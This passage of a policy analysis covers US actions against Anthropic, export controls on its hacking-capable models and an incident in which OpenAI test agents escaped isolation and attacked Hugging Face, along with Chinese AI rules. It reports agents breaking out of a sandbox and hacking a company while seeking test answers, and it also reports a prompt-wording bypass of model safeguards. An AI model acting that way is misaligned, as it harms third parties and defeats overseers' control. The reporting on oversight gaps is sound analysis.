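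The government then took an interest in Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities that Anthropic announced in April. On April 17, White House officials discussed working with the company on the model. According to news reports from about that time, the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying it. The government gave Lin no evidence to explain why it would work on such projects with a company it considered an intolerable risk.

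This is strong evidence against the claim that officials expected Anthropic to betray them. It is weaker evidence against the argument about dependence, because relying on a supplier can itself be a reason to worry about its conditions. Using Mythos to find software flaws also does not involve surveillance of Americans or autonomous weapons, so those two limits would not restrict that use.

The designation may also discourage developers from disclosing their doubts or the tasks their models do badly. Anthropic put its limits in writing, so the Pentagon knew about them before it relied on Claude. Other developers may conclude that stating limits openly can lead to exclusion. Thirty-eight people who work at major AI companies told Lin that the government's actions could discourage experts from discussing how the technology might go wrong. Officers might then discover during combat a weakness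 that the developer had been afraid to mention.

### What the label did in practice

The effects began before the formal designation. On February 27, the personnel office blocked Claude, and the General Services Administration, which buys for other agencies, suspended it on a shared AI platform. Treasury, the State Department, Homeland Security and others followed within days, and the agency responsible for nuclear weapons issued stop-work orders. The Pentagon then ordered military offices in a memo to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Lin's order dates the memo to March 5, but Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which follows the D.C. Circuit's opinion, dates it to March 6.

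More than a hundred companies contacted Anthropic, worried about the risk of doing business with it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a rival's model for its Food and Drug Administration work. Anthropic estimated that, if the measures stayed in force, it would lose at least half its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

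Much of this stopped after Lin's injunction of March 26. In April, National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* reported that the administration was apparently obeying the injunction and letting government employees and contractors keep using Claude. The government later cited Anthropic's growing revenue as evidence that the label had done little harm, but Lin gave this little weight because the growth came after she had blocked the measures.

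The injunction did not cover the § 4713 designation, which has stayed in force. It is unclear how far the Pentagon has carried it out. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* says that the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude, but government lawyers told Lin that the company's federal contracts had not ended.

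The two rulings leave Anthropic under narrower restrictions than Trump and Hegseth announced in February. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it. But it can't rely on § 3252 or forbid contractors from using Claude in their other business, and civilian agencies can't enforce Trump's order.

### How the treatment compares with Huawei's

Huawei is the best-known company that the United States has excluded on supply chain grounds. American officials feared that Beijing could order the company to spy through its telephone equipment or disrupt the networks that used it.

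| | Huawei | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Congress and several agencies, over years | The President and Hegseth, within a week |
| The fear | A foreign government could use its equipment against Americans | The company could limit or alter what Claude does for the military |
| Sales to the government | Banned at all federal agencies since 2019 | Excluded by the Pentagon |
| Contractors | Agencies can't hire companies that rely on its equipment, with some exceptions | Contractors can't use Claude in Pentagon work |
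| Buying American technology | Suppliers have needed a licence since 2019 | No restriction |
| Private American customers | Regulators block new equipment, and Congress pays small telephone companies to remove the old | No restriction |

Huawei has been treated much more harshly overall, but for a few weeks Hegseth's order to contractors was, as written, broader than the Huawei rule. That rule stops agencies from hiring companies that rely on Huawei equipment. Hegseth prohibited contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, which would have included renting it computers or selling it office furniture. Congress had authorised the Huawei ban, which a federal judge in Texas upheld in 2020, but it had not authorised Hegseth's order.

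The Huawei and Anthropic cases both concern a supplier's power over something the government depends on. Officials had to show only that Huawei could sabotage a network and that Beijing might insist on it, not that Huawei had done so. The D.C. Circuit's majority did not require evidence that Anthropic had bad intent. If the danger is control over important technology, it is consistent to worry about American suppliers as well as Chinese ones.

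However, Anthropic could probably have avoided the designation by accepting one clause, whereas Huawei cannot sign a contract that removes it from Beijing's reach. Michael was still offering Anthropic a deal the day after the designation. The government later claimed that Anthropic might poison its models regardless of any contract. If true, this would put the company closer to Huawei's position, but officials did not act as though they believed it in March.

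### The petition for rehearing

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes its argument that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility. The company also says that he skipped the notice Congress required, and that the decision conflicts with Lin's ruling and with earlier rulings by the Supreme Court and the D.C. Circuit. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's warning that American companies could be punished for refusing Pentagon demands.

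Critics of the ruling have concentrated on the word "manipulate." Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied on a dictionary for key points when Congress's statements about the law describe different threats. This criticism is fair if the text is ambiguous, but judges who think the words are clear will see no need to consult those statements.

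As of November 20, the full court had not decided whether to take the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to take it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases in eight years are weak evidence for this forecast, since appeals courts reject most such petitions. But the dissent and the conflict with the California ruling make this petition stronger than most.

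If the court takes the case, it will normally set aside the September decision while it reconsiders. If it refuses, Anthropic can ask the Supreme Court to hear the case. Unless one of those courts changes the majority's reading of § 4713, the heads of other federal agencies can also use that section against American suppliers that openly limit how the government may use their products.

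## How the United States handles dangerous systems built by its own companies

The Pentagon excluded Anthropic because of the limits in its contract, not because Claude was too capable. But the capabilities of some American models now worry officials regardless of contract terms. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models because of their hacking ability. The next month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another American company's systems. Officials had no law written for either case and responded to them very differently.

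### Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company decided not to put it on general sale. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could fix their own software first. MeriTalk reports that Anthropic wanted to release models of the same class once it had better safeguards. An outside review by Epoch AI, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them.

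Anthropic made the decision itself and chose who got access. When it later added partners, it estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. The government's role was to receive briefings. A company official told Defense One (2026) that Anthropic had briefed the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, and that involving officials early was "a priority from the start." At the time, Anthropic was suing the government over the supply chain designation.

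No federal law required Anthropic to hold the model back. Even the revoked 2023 order would only have required it to report its training and test results. California's law on leading AI developers, which took effect in January 2026, came closest to imposing a legal duty. It requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If a developer's plan commits it to withholding a model with certain abilities, the state can penalise it for releasing that model. But developers write their own plans, so a less cautious company with the same model could have promised less and sold it in April.

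Anthropic's restraint was also temporary. On June 9 the company released Fable 5, which it described as a Mythos-class model with safeguards for general use. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that less than three months earlier Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Both judgments may have been right, since the company had doubled the number of staff working on safeguards in the month before the launch. Federal law let Anthropic decide for itself whether the safeguards were sufficient.

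### Export controls on an American model

Researchers at Amazon found a way to word requests so that Anthropic's Fable 5 model identified software flaws its safeguards should have kept it from looking for. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards for trusted partners. The requirement covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, as Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

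Commerce had often sent chip companies such "is-informed" letters, which tell a company privately that it needs a licence for particular exports, usually to particular buyers in China. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says that the letter to Anthropic cited two powers, one that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security and another that covers exports that might reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia.

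Using those powers against an AI model was new in two ways. Commerce treated a model itself, as distinct from its parameters or source code, as controlled technology for the first time. It also counted a foreigner's use of the model over the internet as an export, although it had long held that remote access was not one. Congress was then considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that at least some lawmakers thought it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter.

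The letter shows that Washington has treated the capability of a domestic system as a security matter at least once. But officials used a tool that sorts people by nationality, which was poorly suited to the danger. A Canadian engineer at Anthropic's San Francisco office needed a licence to use the model she worked on. The letter did not bar an American criminal in Ohio, who lost access only because Anthropic could not tell citizens from foreigners.

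Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the government's letter gave no details of the concern, and that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases. Its later *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that every other model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If so, a foreign hacker shut out of Fable 5 could have got the same help from a Chinese model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, though it says CAISI tested the safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong.

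The government had reason to act quickly, because officials who learn that someone has bypassed a powerful hacking model's safeguards cannot know how serious the problem is until the bypass has been tested. The law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the public record gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but it found no precedent for a licence requirement covering every foreigner worldwide.

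Commerce exempted certain trusted partners of Mythos 5 on June 26. Four days later it told Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required" for either Mythos 5 or Fable 5, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99 percent of cases but also refused more harmless programming requests. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, Bove (2026) reports.

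Zhipu has been on the Entity List since January 2025, while Anthropic's restrictions ended after 18 days, following one change to its product. During those 18 days, however, the American company was arguably worse off, because Zhipu could still sell its best model to anyone who wanted it.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that some people suspected officials of singling Anthropic out because of its quarrel with the Pentagon. The letter was private, so the suspicion was hard to confirm or dismiss. An innocent explanation is that Amazon's report was about Anthropic's model and not a competitor's. Another developer was more cautious after the letter. On June 26, at the government's request, it released its new models only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with officials. Compliance was voluntary, but the company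 had just seen the government force Anthropic's best product off the market.

### The Hugging Face break-in and the response

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of experimental models in what should have been an isolated environment. Some of the agents got out, and about 700 of them spent roughly two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share models and data. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack anyone. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to their test, and found that they had accessed five customer datasets.

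According to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), people familiar with the investigation said that OpenAI noticed the attack only after the FBI had heard about it. The following week, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington pressing for a quick rollout of the model responsible.

| Who responded | When in 2026 | What they did | Could they compel OpenAI to cooperate? |
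|---|---|---|---|
| Fifteen state attorneys general, led by Iowa's | August | Told OpenAI to preserve its records | Not by letter alone |
| METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models | August | Published an inquiry into the agents' behaviour | No |
| Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Van Hollen | September | Sent questions and asked for federal access to information | Not without a subpoena |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Summer and autumn | Investigated OpenAI and Anthropic | Yes |
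| California's attorney general | September to November | Served a subpoena, then sued | Yes |

The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from the non-profit METR. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research carried out the investigation, spending a total of six days at OpenAI. That is very little time to understand why hundreds of agents joined an attack. OpenAI could redact the report, but METR says the company removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it. According to The Decoder, METR has since called for deeper investigations in which outsiders could run the models, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. The National Transportation Safety Board can legally demand this kind of evidence after a plane crash, but no federal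 body has that job for AI, so METR depends on the company's consent.

Hawley, a Missouri Republican, gave OpenAI until October 1 to answer 16 questions. Stanciuc's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (2026) reports that he called the company reckless for continuing to test after it had detected the behaviour. Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess OpenAI's models, which suggests that they did not already have it. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) also describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders that would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a federal regulator had written safety rules.

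California went furthest by suing OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the suit in a San Francisco court on November 16 for unfair competition and public nuisance, which are general claims much older than AI. The state argues that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major developer had identified, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

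The state can ask for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and the company it oversees. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalty would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. A court could count violations differently, for instance by the number of people misled, and reach a far larger figure. The request for a binding order to change how OpenAI tests its models probably matters more, because such an order would give California's courts a power over a leading developer's internal testing that no federal agency has.

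The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking statute, is poorly suited to this kind of case. Prosecutors must show that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, and nobody at OpenAI intended a break-in. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, says in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) that the published reports would read like a criminal confession if "OpenAI employee" replaced "AI agent". Leonard Bailey, a former head of a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not bring such a charge under the present statute. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer in private practice, thinks a developer that has seen several of these attacks can no longer say it didn't know they could happen. His argument gets stronger with each incident, but it stretches the statute, because expecting that some agent may escape is different from knowing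 about a particular break-in.

### What a Chinese developer would probably have faced

How officials have treated Chinese companies in other cases can only suggest what would have followed if agents belonging to Moonshot, in Beijing, had done the same thing to Hugging Face, an American company.

Commerce could have put Moonshot on the Entity List without warning it. A real break-in is stronger evidence than the description of Zhipu's research that Commerce published. Treasury could also have used a 2015 order on cyberattacks, which applies only to attackers abroad, to freeze any American assets Moonshot had. Many officials would have assumed at first that the Chinese government was behind the break-in.

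Their assumption would have been partly excusable, because METR could not have spent six days in Moonshot's offices, and without the agents' records an accident is hard to tell from an attack. An American developer can show investigators that nobody ordered an attack, but a Chinese developer might be unable to prove this, or its government might not let it try.

Still, a harsh response was not certain. Officials had held back DeepSeek's listing to protect the trade truce, and they might have done the same for Moonshot. The tools they would have considered are easier to predict than whether they would have used them, and consumer protection law would not have been among their first choices.

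### Federal rules on leading American developers

The main federal policy is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. According to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), he had been due to sign a stronger draft on May 21 but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns.

The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs several agencies to build a classified set of tests for hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models." A developer may choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to select those partners. The order's section on this process states that it does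 not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls the order voluntary in form but thinks it sets up a significant process for reviewing models before release.

This order sorts models by what they can do, without regard to computation or nationality. The Treasury Secretary is one of the officials responsible for setting its threshold. Four months later, Treasury justified its proposed ban on investment in Chinese AI partly by doubting that anyone could usefully distinguish the most advanced models. Treasury's position is partly defensible because American developers can hand over a model for secret testing, whereas an investor looking at a private startup in Hangzhou can't run the NSA's benchmark. But CAISI regularly downloads and tests Chinese open-weight models, so the government can measure the capability of many of the models that worry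 it most.

The order adds to earlier agreements. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the office now called CAISI test their models before release. After the June dispute, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, faster reports of serious bypasses, and computing power for official tests. It also called for strong regulation that would make such rules law for every leading developer. Anthropic had good reason to prefer a written procedure, since it had just lost its main product for 18 days.

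On October 4 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force." Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and the FTC's chairman head it, according to Ruberry (2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Its members also include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the force will consult AI companies, infrastructure operators, and consumer and religious groups.

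The Super Intelligence Force, a presidential task force, began work in mid-October 2026 with a 120-day deadline, which should fall in February 2027. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that it told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated." Putting an intelligence chief in charge shows that the administration now sees domestic AI as partly a security matter. But a presidential task force can't create a legal duty to report, and it is unclear what would happen to a developer that didn't report an incident.

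The President's statements are compatible with several outcomes. Reuters, in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (November 2026), quotes him as saying "I don't mind guardrails," provided they do not leave the United States far behind China. On November 19 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation," according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (November 2026). The two remarks are consistent if the guardrails are voluntary, as they are in the June order.

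The FTC has stronger legal powers. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) that the agency was investigating possible violations of consumer protection law. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026). The agency can act against unfair or deceptive practices, so a company that says its testing is secure when it isn't may face enforcement. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first offence of this kind, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company violates it.

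On November 12 Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to stop them from developing more advanced models. *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, November 2026) reports that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and quotes company leaders' warnings about the danger to humanity. Judges will probably hesitate to halt an industry under a general consumer law, but the suit shows how heavily plaintiffs must rely on such laws when no specific one exists.

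### State laws and the attempt to override them

California and New York have passed laws on the most capable models. California's law requires the developers it covers to publish and follow a risk plan, and to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. New York's law, due to take effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report.

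Even a specific law can miss a case like the attack on Hugging Face. Several of the incident categories in California's law require a death or an injury, and OpenAI's agents hurt nobody. Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but excludes behaviour that a test was designed to provoke. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability when they attacked an outside company, so lawyers could argue either way about whether it had to report the attack.

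Federal policy has opposed state AI laws. The law firm Lathrop GPM links the June order to a December 2025 order aimed at overriding them. The Justice Department has joined a lawsuit by the developer xAI against Colorado's law on discriminatory algorithms, and a bipartisan draft bill in Congress would temporarily suspend certain state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Supporters of overriding state laws argue that developers can't sensibly follow fifty sets of rules. Thirty-six attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress to oppose an earlier attempt (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025)). Their objection is stronger while the federal rules are voluntary, because overriding a state's reporting requirement would leave developers with no duty to report.

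### How the instruments compare

| Subject | Chinese developer | American developer |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | American investors face bans or must report deals | No such limits |
| Chips and other technology | Suppliers often need licences | No licence to buy at home |
| Foreign users of its models | No American limits | Free, except for the June 2026 controls on two models |
| Federal customers | Laws exclude it by origin | Agencies decide case by case, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic |
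| Misleading consumers | Consumer law applies but is hard to enforce | The FTC and the states can investigate and sue |
| Damage to others | Victims can sue but may never collect | Victims can sue a company with American assets |
| Testing before release | Officials usually wait for the public release | Developers can volunteer early access |

The tools officials use on Chinese developers mostly work in advance and apply to whole groups of companies. Officials usually need a particular product, promise or accident before they can act against an American company. The two measures against Anthropic are exceptions to this pattern.

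The US government has less power over American developers than over foreign ones, partly for constitutional reasons. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize American steel mills without authority from Congress, even during a war. Presidents have much wider power over foreign business because Congress gave it to them. The emergency statute behind most sanctions, for example, applies only to transactions or property in which a foreign country or person has an interest. American developers also have rights that a company in Hangzhou with no American presence lacks, including notice and a hearing. They might argue that the First Amendment protects publishing a model, but courts have not settled the question. In 2020 the Supreme Court held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights.

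Congress can regulate dangerous domestic products. Any company, whoever owns it, needs federal approval to sell a new drug or run a nuclear reactor. Congress could also require tests before a developer releases a model with strong hacking abilities, and a carefully written law would probably survive in court. The obstacle is mainly political, since the administration believes such a rule would slow American developers and help Chinese ones.

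A federal investigator can also question OpenAI's engineers, read its records and take it to court, so the government can wait for evidence before acting. It can do none of this to Moonshot, which makes cutting off supplies in advance more attractive. This is a fair argument for using different tools, provided officials use their access to American developers. In the Hugging Face case, a state attorney general and a non-profit with three researchers uncovered much of what the public knows.

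### What the difference leaves uncovered

The largest gap concerns unreleased models. OpenAI's agents escaped during internal testing. The June order offers the government access shortly before a developer shares a model with partners, which may be months after the developer's staff began running it. A company could follow the voluntary framework and still lose control of its agents before the 30 days began.

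Incident reporting is also weak. If California's figures are right, the public knew about only a third of the times OpenAI lost control of agents in testing. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank what would most improve AI security. Sharing information about threats and incidents came second in importance, behind a national strategy to deter foreign governments from stealing or sabotaging AI. Some of the paper's contributors work for companies that sell AI security services, though they would not obviously profit from a reporting system. Developers have little reason to volunteer such reports while the same facts can appear in a lawsuit against them, as happened to OpenAI. Airlines face a similar problem, and federal aviation authorities address it by limiting penalties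 for pilots who promptly report their own mistakes.

American rules can make it harder for foreign developers such as Moonshot to rent chips, but they do not require these companies to isolate their agents during tests or to warn anyone if some escape. The November rule on rented chips could even reduce what American officials can see, if Chinese developers move their work from data centres in Malaysia to China.

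## How China and Europe treat foreign and domestic developers

Chinese rules could require Moonshot to isolate its agents during tests, which American rules can't do. China treats Moonshot as a domestic developer and OpenAI as a foreign one. Both are foreign to the European Union, where governments and companies already depend heavily on American technology.

### China's National Intelligence Law

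American officials who call Chinese developers dangerous often cite China's National Intelligence Law of 2017. Under Article 7, organisations and citizens "shall support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work according to law" (translation from Tanner 2017, *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*). Article 14 lets intelligence agencies demand this help, and Article 17 lets officials commandeer communications equipment and buildings. The law does not define "intelligence" or expressly let anyone refuse. Tanner argues that earlier laws mainly made companies help catch foreign spies, while this one makes them help China's own intelligence gathering.

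Some read China's National Intelligence Law more narrowly. Gu Bin of Beijing Foreign Studies University wrote in the Financial Times that Article 7 does not authorise pre-emptive spying and that intelligence work under the law must be defensive. In 2018 Huawei submitted a Chinese law firm's opinion that the law did not cover Huawei's subsidiaries and employees outside China. Mannheimer Swartling, a Swedish law firm, concluded in 2019 that the law covered all Chinese citizens and could cover foreign subsidiaries, but the firm worked from an English translation and did not apply Chinese methods of interpretation.

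It is also unclear what happens to a company that refuses to help. Clarke (2026), in *No, New York Times*, finds no penalty in the law for breaching Article 7. Article 28 allows up to 15 days' detention for "preventing" intelligence work, which may or may not include simply refusing. He quotes Jeremy Daum, another specialist in Chinese law, who points out that under the rules for an earlier counter-espionage law, a refusal was punishable only if it amounted to intentional obstruction or involved violence or threats.

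Both scholars think this gap makes little practical difference, because officials can threaten a company without any legal basis and the company can't rely on a court to protect it. But Clarke calls it "preposterous" to say that every Chinese citizen is doing intelligence work. The law is therefore good evidence of what Beijing could demand from DeepSeek, but it doesn't show that Beijing has demanded anything. The Government of Canada's *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions* says the law partly codified existing practice. If so, Chinese companies were in much the same position before 2017, and repealing the law would not make their apps much safer.

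The law can also affect American companies. Tanner notes that the duty on "organizations" is not limited to Chinese ones. The US government's counterintelligence centre, NCSC (2023), warned that China's security laws may compel Chinese employees of American companies in China to help Chinese intelligence services. An American developer with an office in Beijing would face some of the same legal risk as DeepSeek.

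### What military-civil fusion requires

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of getting its armed forces, companies and universities to share technology. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015 and in 2017 took charge of a commission to run it. It works mainly through subsidies, contracts and joint laboratories. No general statute requires an AI company to give its models to the military in peacetime, although a 2010 mobilisation law lets the state requisition civilian resources in a war or similar emergency.

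Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai, two American researchers, argued in 2021 that officials in Washington often overstated how complete the policy was, and that Beijing was still struggling to make it work. The evidence on AI developers is mixed. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* finds "no evidence" that AI developers have been deeply involved in China's military industry. But a State Department official accused DeepSeek of supporting military operations, and Reuters found Chinese military tenders in 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek's models.

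These accounts may be compatible, because an army can download an open-weight model without the developer's help. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had built a military chatbot on Meta's Llama, which was not evidence that Meta was working for Beijing. A tender that mentions DeepSeek shows that officers want to use the model, but a contract with the company would be much stronger evidence that it works with the army.

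From Beijing's perspective, American developers look at least as close to their government as Chinese developers do to theirs. According to the Cairo Review, Anthropic has placed engineers inside the National Security Agency to help with cyber operations against China. A Chinese official who applied the Pentagon's test of military ties to American developers could cite this work instead of relying on subsidies or awards.

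### Foreign models and chips in China

Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public must generally pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator. A February 2024 technical standard shows what officials look for. Developers had to test the model with at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, including incitement to subvert state power. The model had to refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 percent of a set it was supposed to answer.

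The standard also required a company building a service on someone else's model to use a registered one. OpenAI could in principle register, but it would have to train its model to meet Chinese political requirements, and it does not offer its products in China. Apple chose Alibaba as its partner for AI features on iPhones sold in China. If a foreign service reaches Chinese users without following the rules, the regulator can have it blocked. A programmer in Shanghai who wants to use Claude faces restrictions from both the Chinese government and Anthropic.

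Chips are more difficult for Beijing because Chinese developers still want American ones. In July 2025 the internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible "backdoors" in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied there were any. The suspicion had some basis, because a bill in Congress would have required exported chips to include a way of verifying their location. That November, Reuters reported that officials had told state-funded data centres to remove foreign AI chips if construction was less than 30 percent complete. Beijing was worried about spying and depending on a supplier that Washington could cut off. Much of the burden of this policy falls on Chinese developers, because Nvidia's chips are still better for training large models.

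### Beijing's controls on its own developers

Chinese developers face more control at home than American developers do. China's regulator had registered 346 generative AI services by March 2025, while the United States has no comparable approval process. But the Chinese process mainly tests a model's responses to the public. It is a poor check on hacking ability, and it did not prevent Moonshot from publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro.

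The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that Chinese officials had also told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, for fear that they might reveal secrets or be detained. The Information reported the next month that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. Neither report cites a published rule, so it is unclear how many people the limits cover.

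China reviews foreign capital too. Since January 2021, foreign investors have needed clearance before gaining control of a Chinese company in a sensitive sector such as important information technology, and in 2026 officials used national security review to undo Meta's purchase of Manus. Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that officials had told some AI companies, including Moonshot, to turn down American money unless the government approved it. An American fund that wants to invest in Moonshot may therefore need to satisfy both the US Treasury, which worries that American money and expertise will help a rival, and Beijing, which worries that American investors will gain influence over a national asset.

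The Cairo Review calls this system "state steering." Beijing can direct a developer through computing power, government purchases, technical standards and party channels, so it rarely needs to take over the company. This steering can be forceful. When the ride-hailing company Didi listed its shares in New York in 2021 despite regulators' concerns, they ordered its app out of Chinese app stores within days and later fined it about $1.2 billion. But leading AI researchers can move abroad or lose interest, so an AI developer under that much pressure might stop producing good models.

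### Whether Beijing sees Chinese AI as a danger

Chinese official writing usually treats domestic AI as something the country needs more of. In *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局*, Yu (2026), who heads a government research academy, cites Xi's view that faster AI development is a strategic question for China.

An essay published on November 16, 2026 in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, gave a stronger warning. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance") (青, 2026) warns that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It says that during an "intelligence explosion," in which AI improves very rapidly, systems might develop goals that people did not intend and even threaten human survival. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the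 strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

The essay blames "certain countries" for treating AI too broadly as a security matter and imposing unilateral export controls. It does not name a Chinese model as a danger or ask Chinese developers to slow down. It proposes starting international cooperation with less sensitive subjects, such as weather warnings and public health. Some readers thought the warning was the journal's own view and not a change of policy, according to jacquesthibs. But an author who wanted only to embarrass Washington would have had little reason to raise human extinction, since that danger would apply to Chinese systems as well.

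Earlier articles in state media had presented the danger as American. In July, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (钟, 2026), published on Qiushi's website, cited the Hugging Face break-in, carried out by an American developer's agents, as proof that the American market-led approach paid too little attention to safety. *驾驭好人工智能这匹千里马* (孟, 2026), a column in the party newspaper People's Daily, added that safeguards had prevented closed models from helping to analyse the attack. Engineers at Hugging Face, also an American company, finished the investigation with a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2, a model from Zhipu, which is on the Entity List. The column treats this as an argument for open models, but the same lack of restrictions would also help an attacker.

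China's plans for regulation offer better evidence of concern about domestic systems. A government safety framework warns that AI may show a "self-accelerating trend" (Thorbecke, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, 2026). On November 3, Wang Ruomeng, an official at China's economic planning agency, said the government would speed up work on a comprehensive AI law. He also promised safety standards covering AI systems from development to use. Developers and operators would have to manage risks better and disclose incidents and vulnerabilities, according to *中国给AI装上“安全阀* (凤凰网 [Phoenix], 2026). They would also get transition periods and supervised "sandboxes" for experiments.

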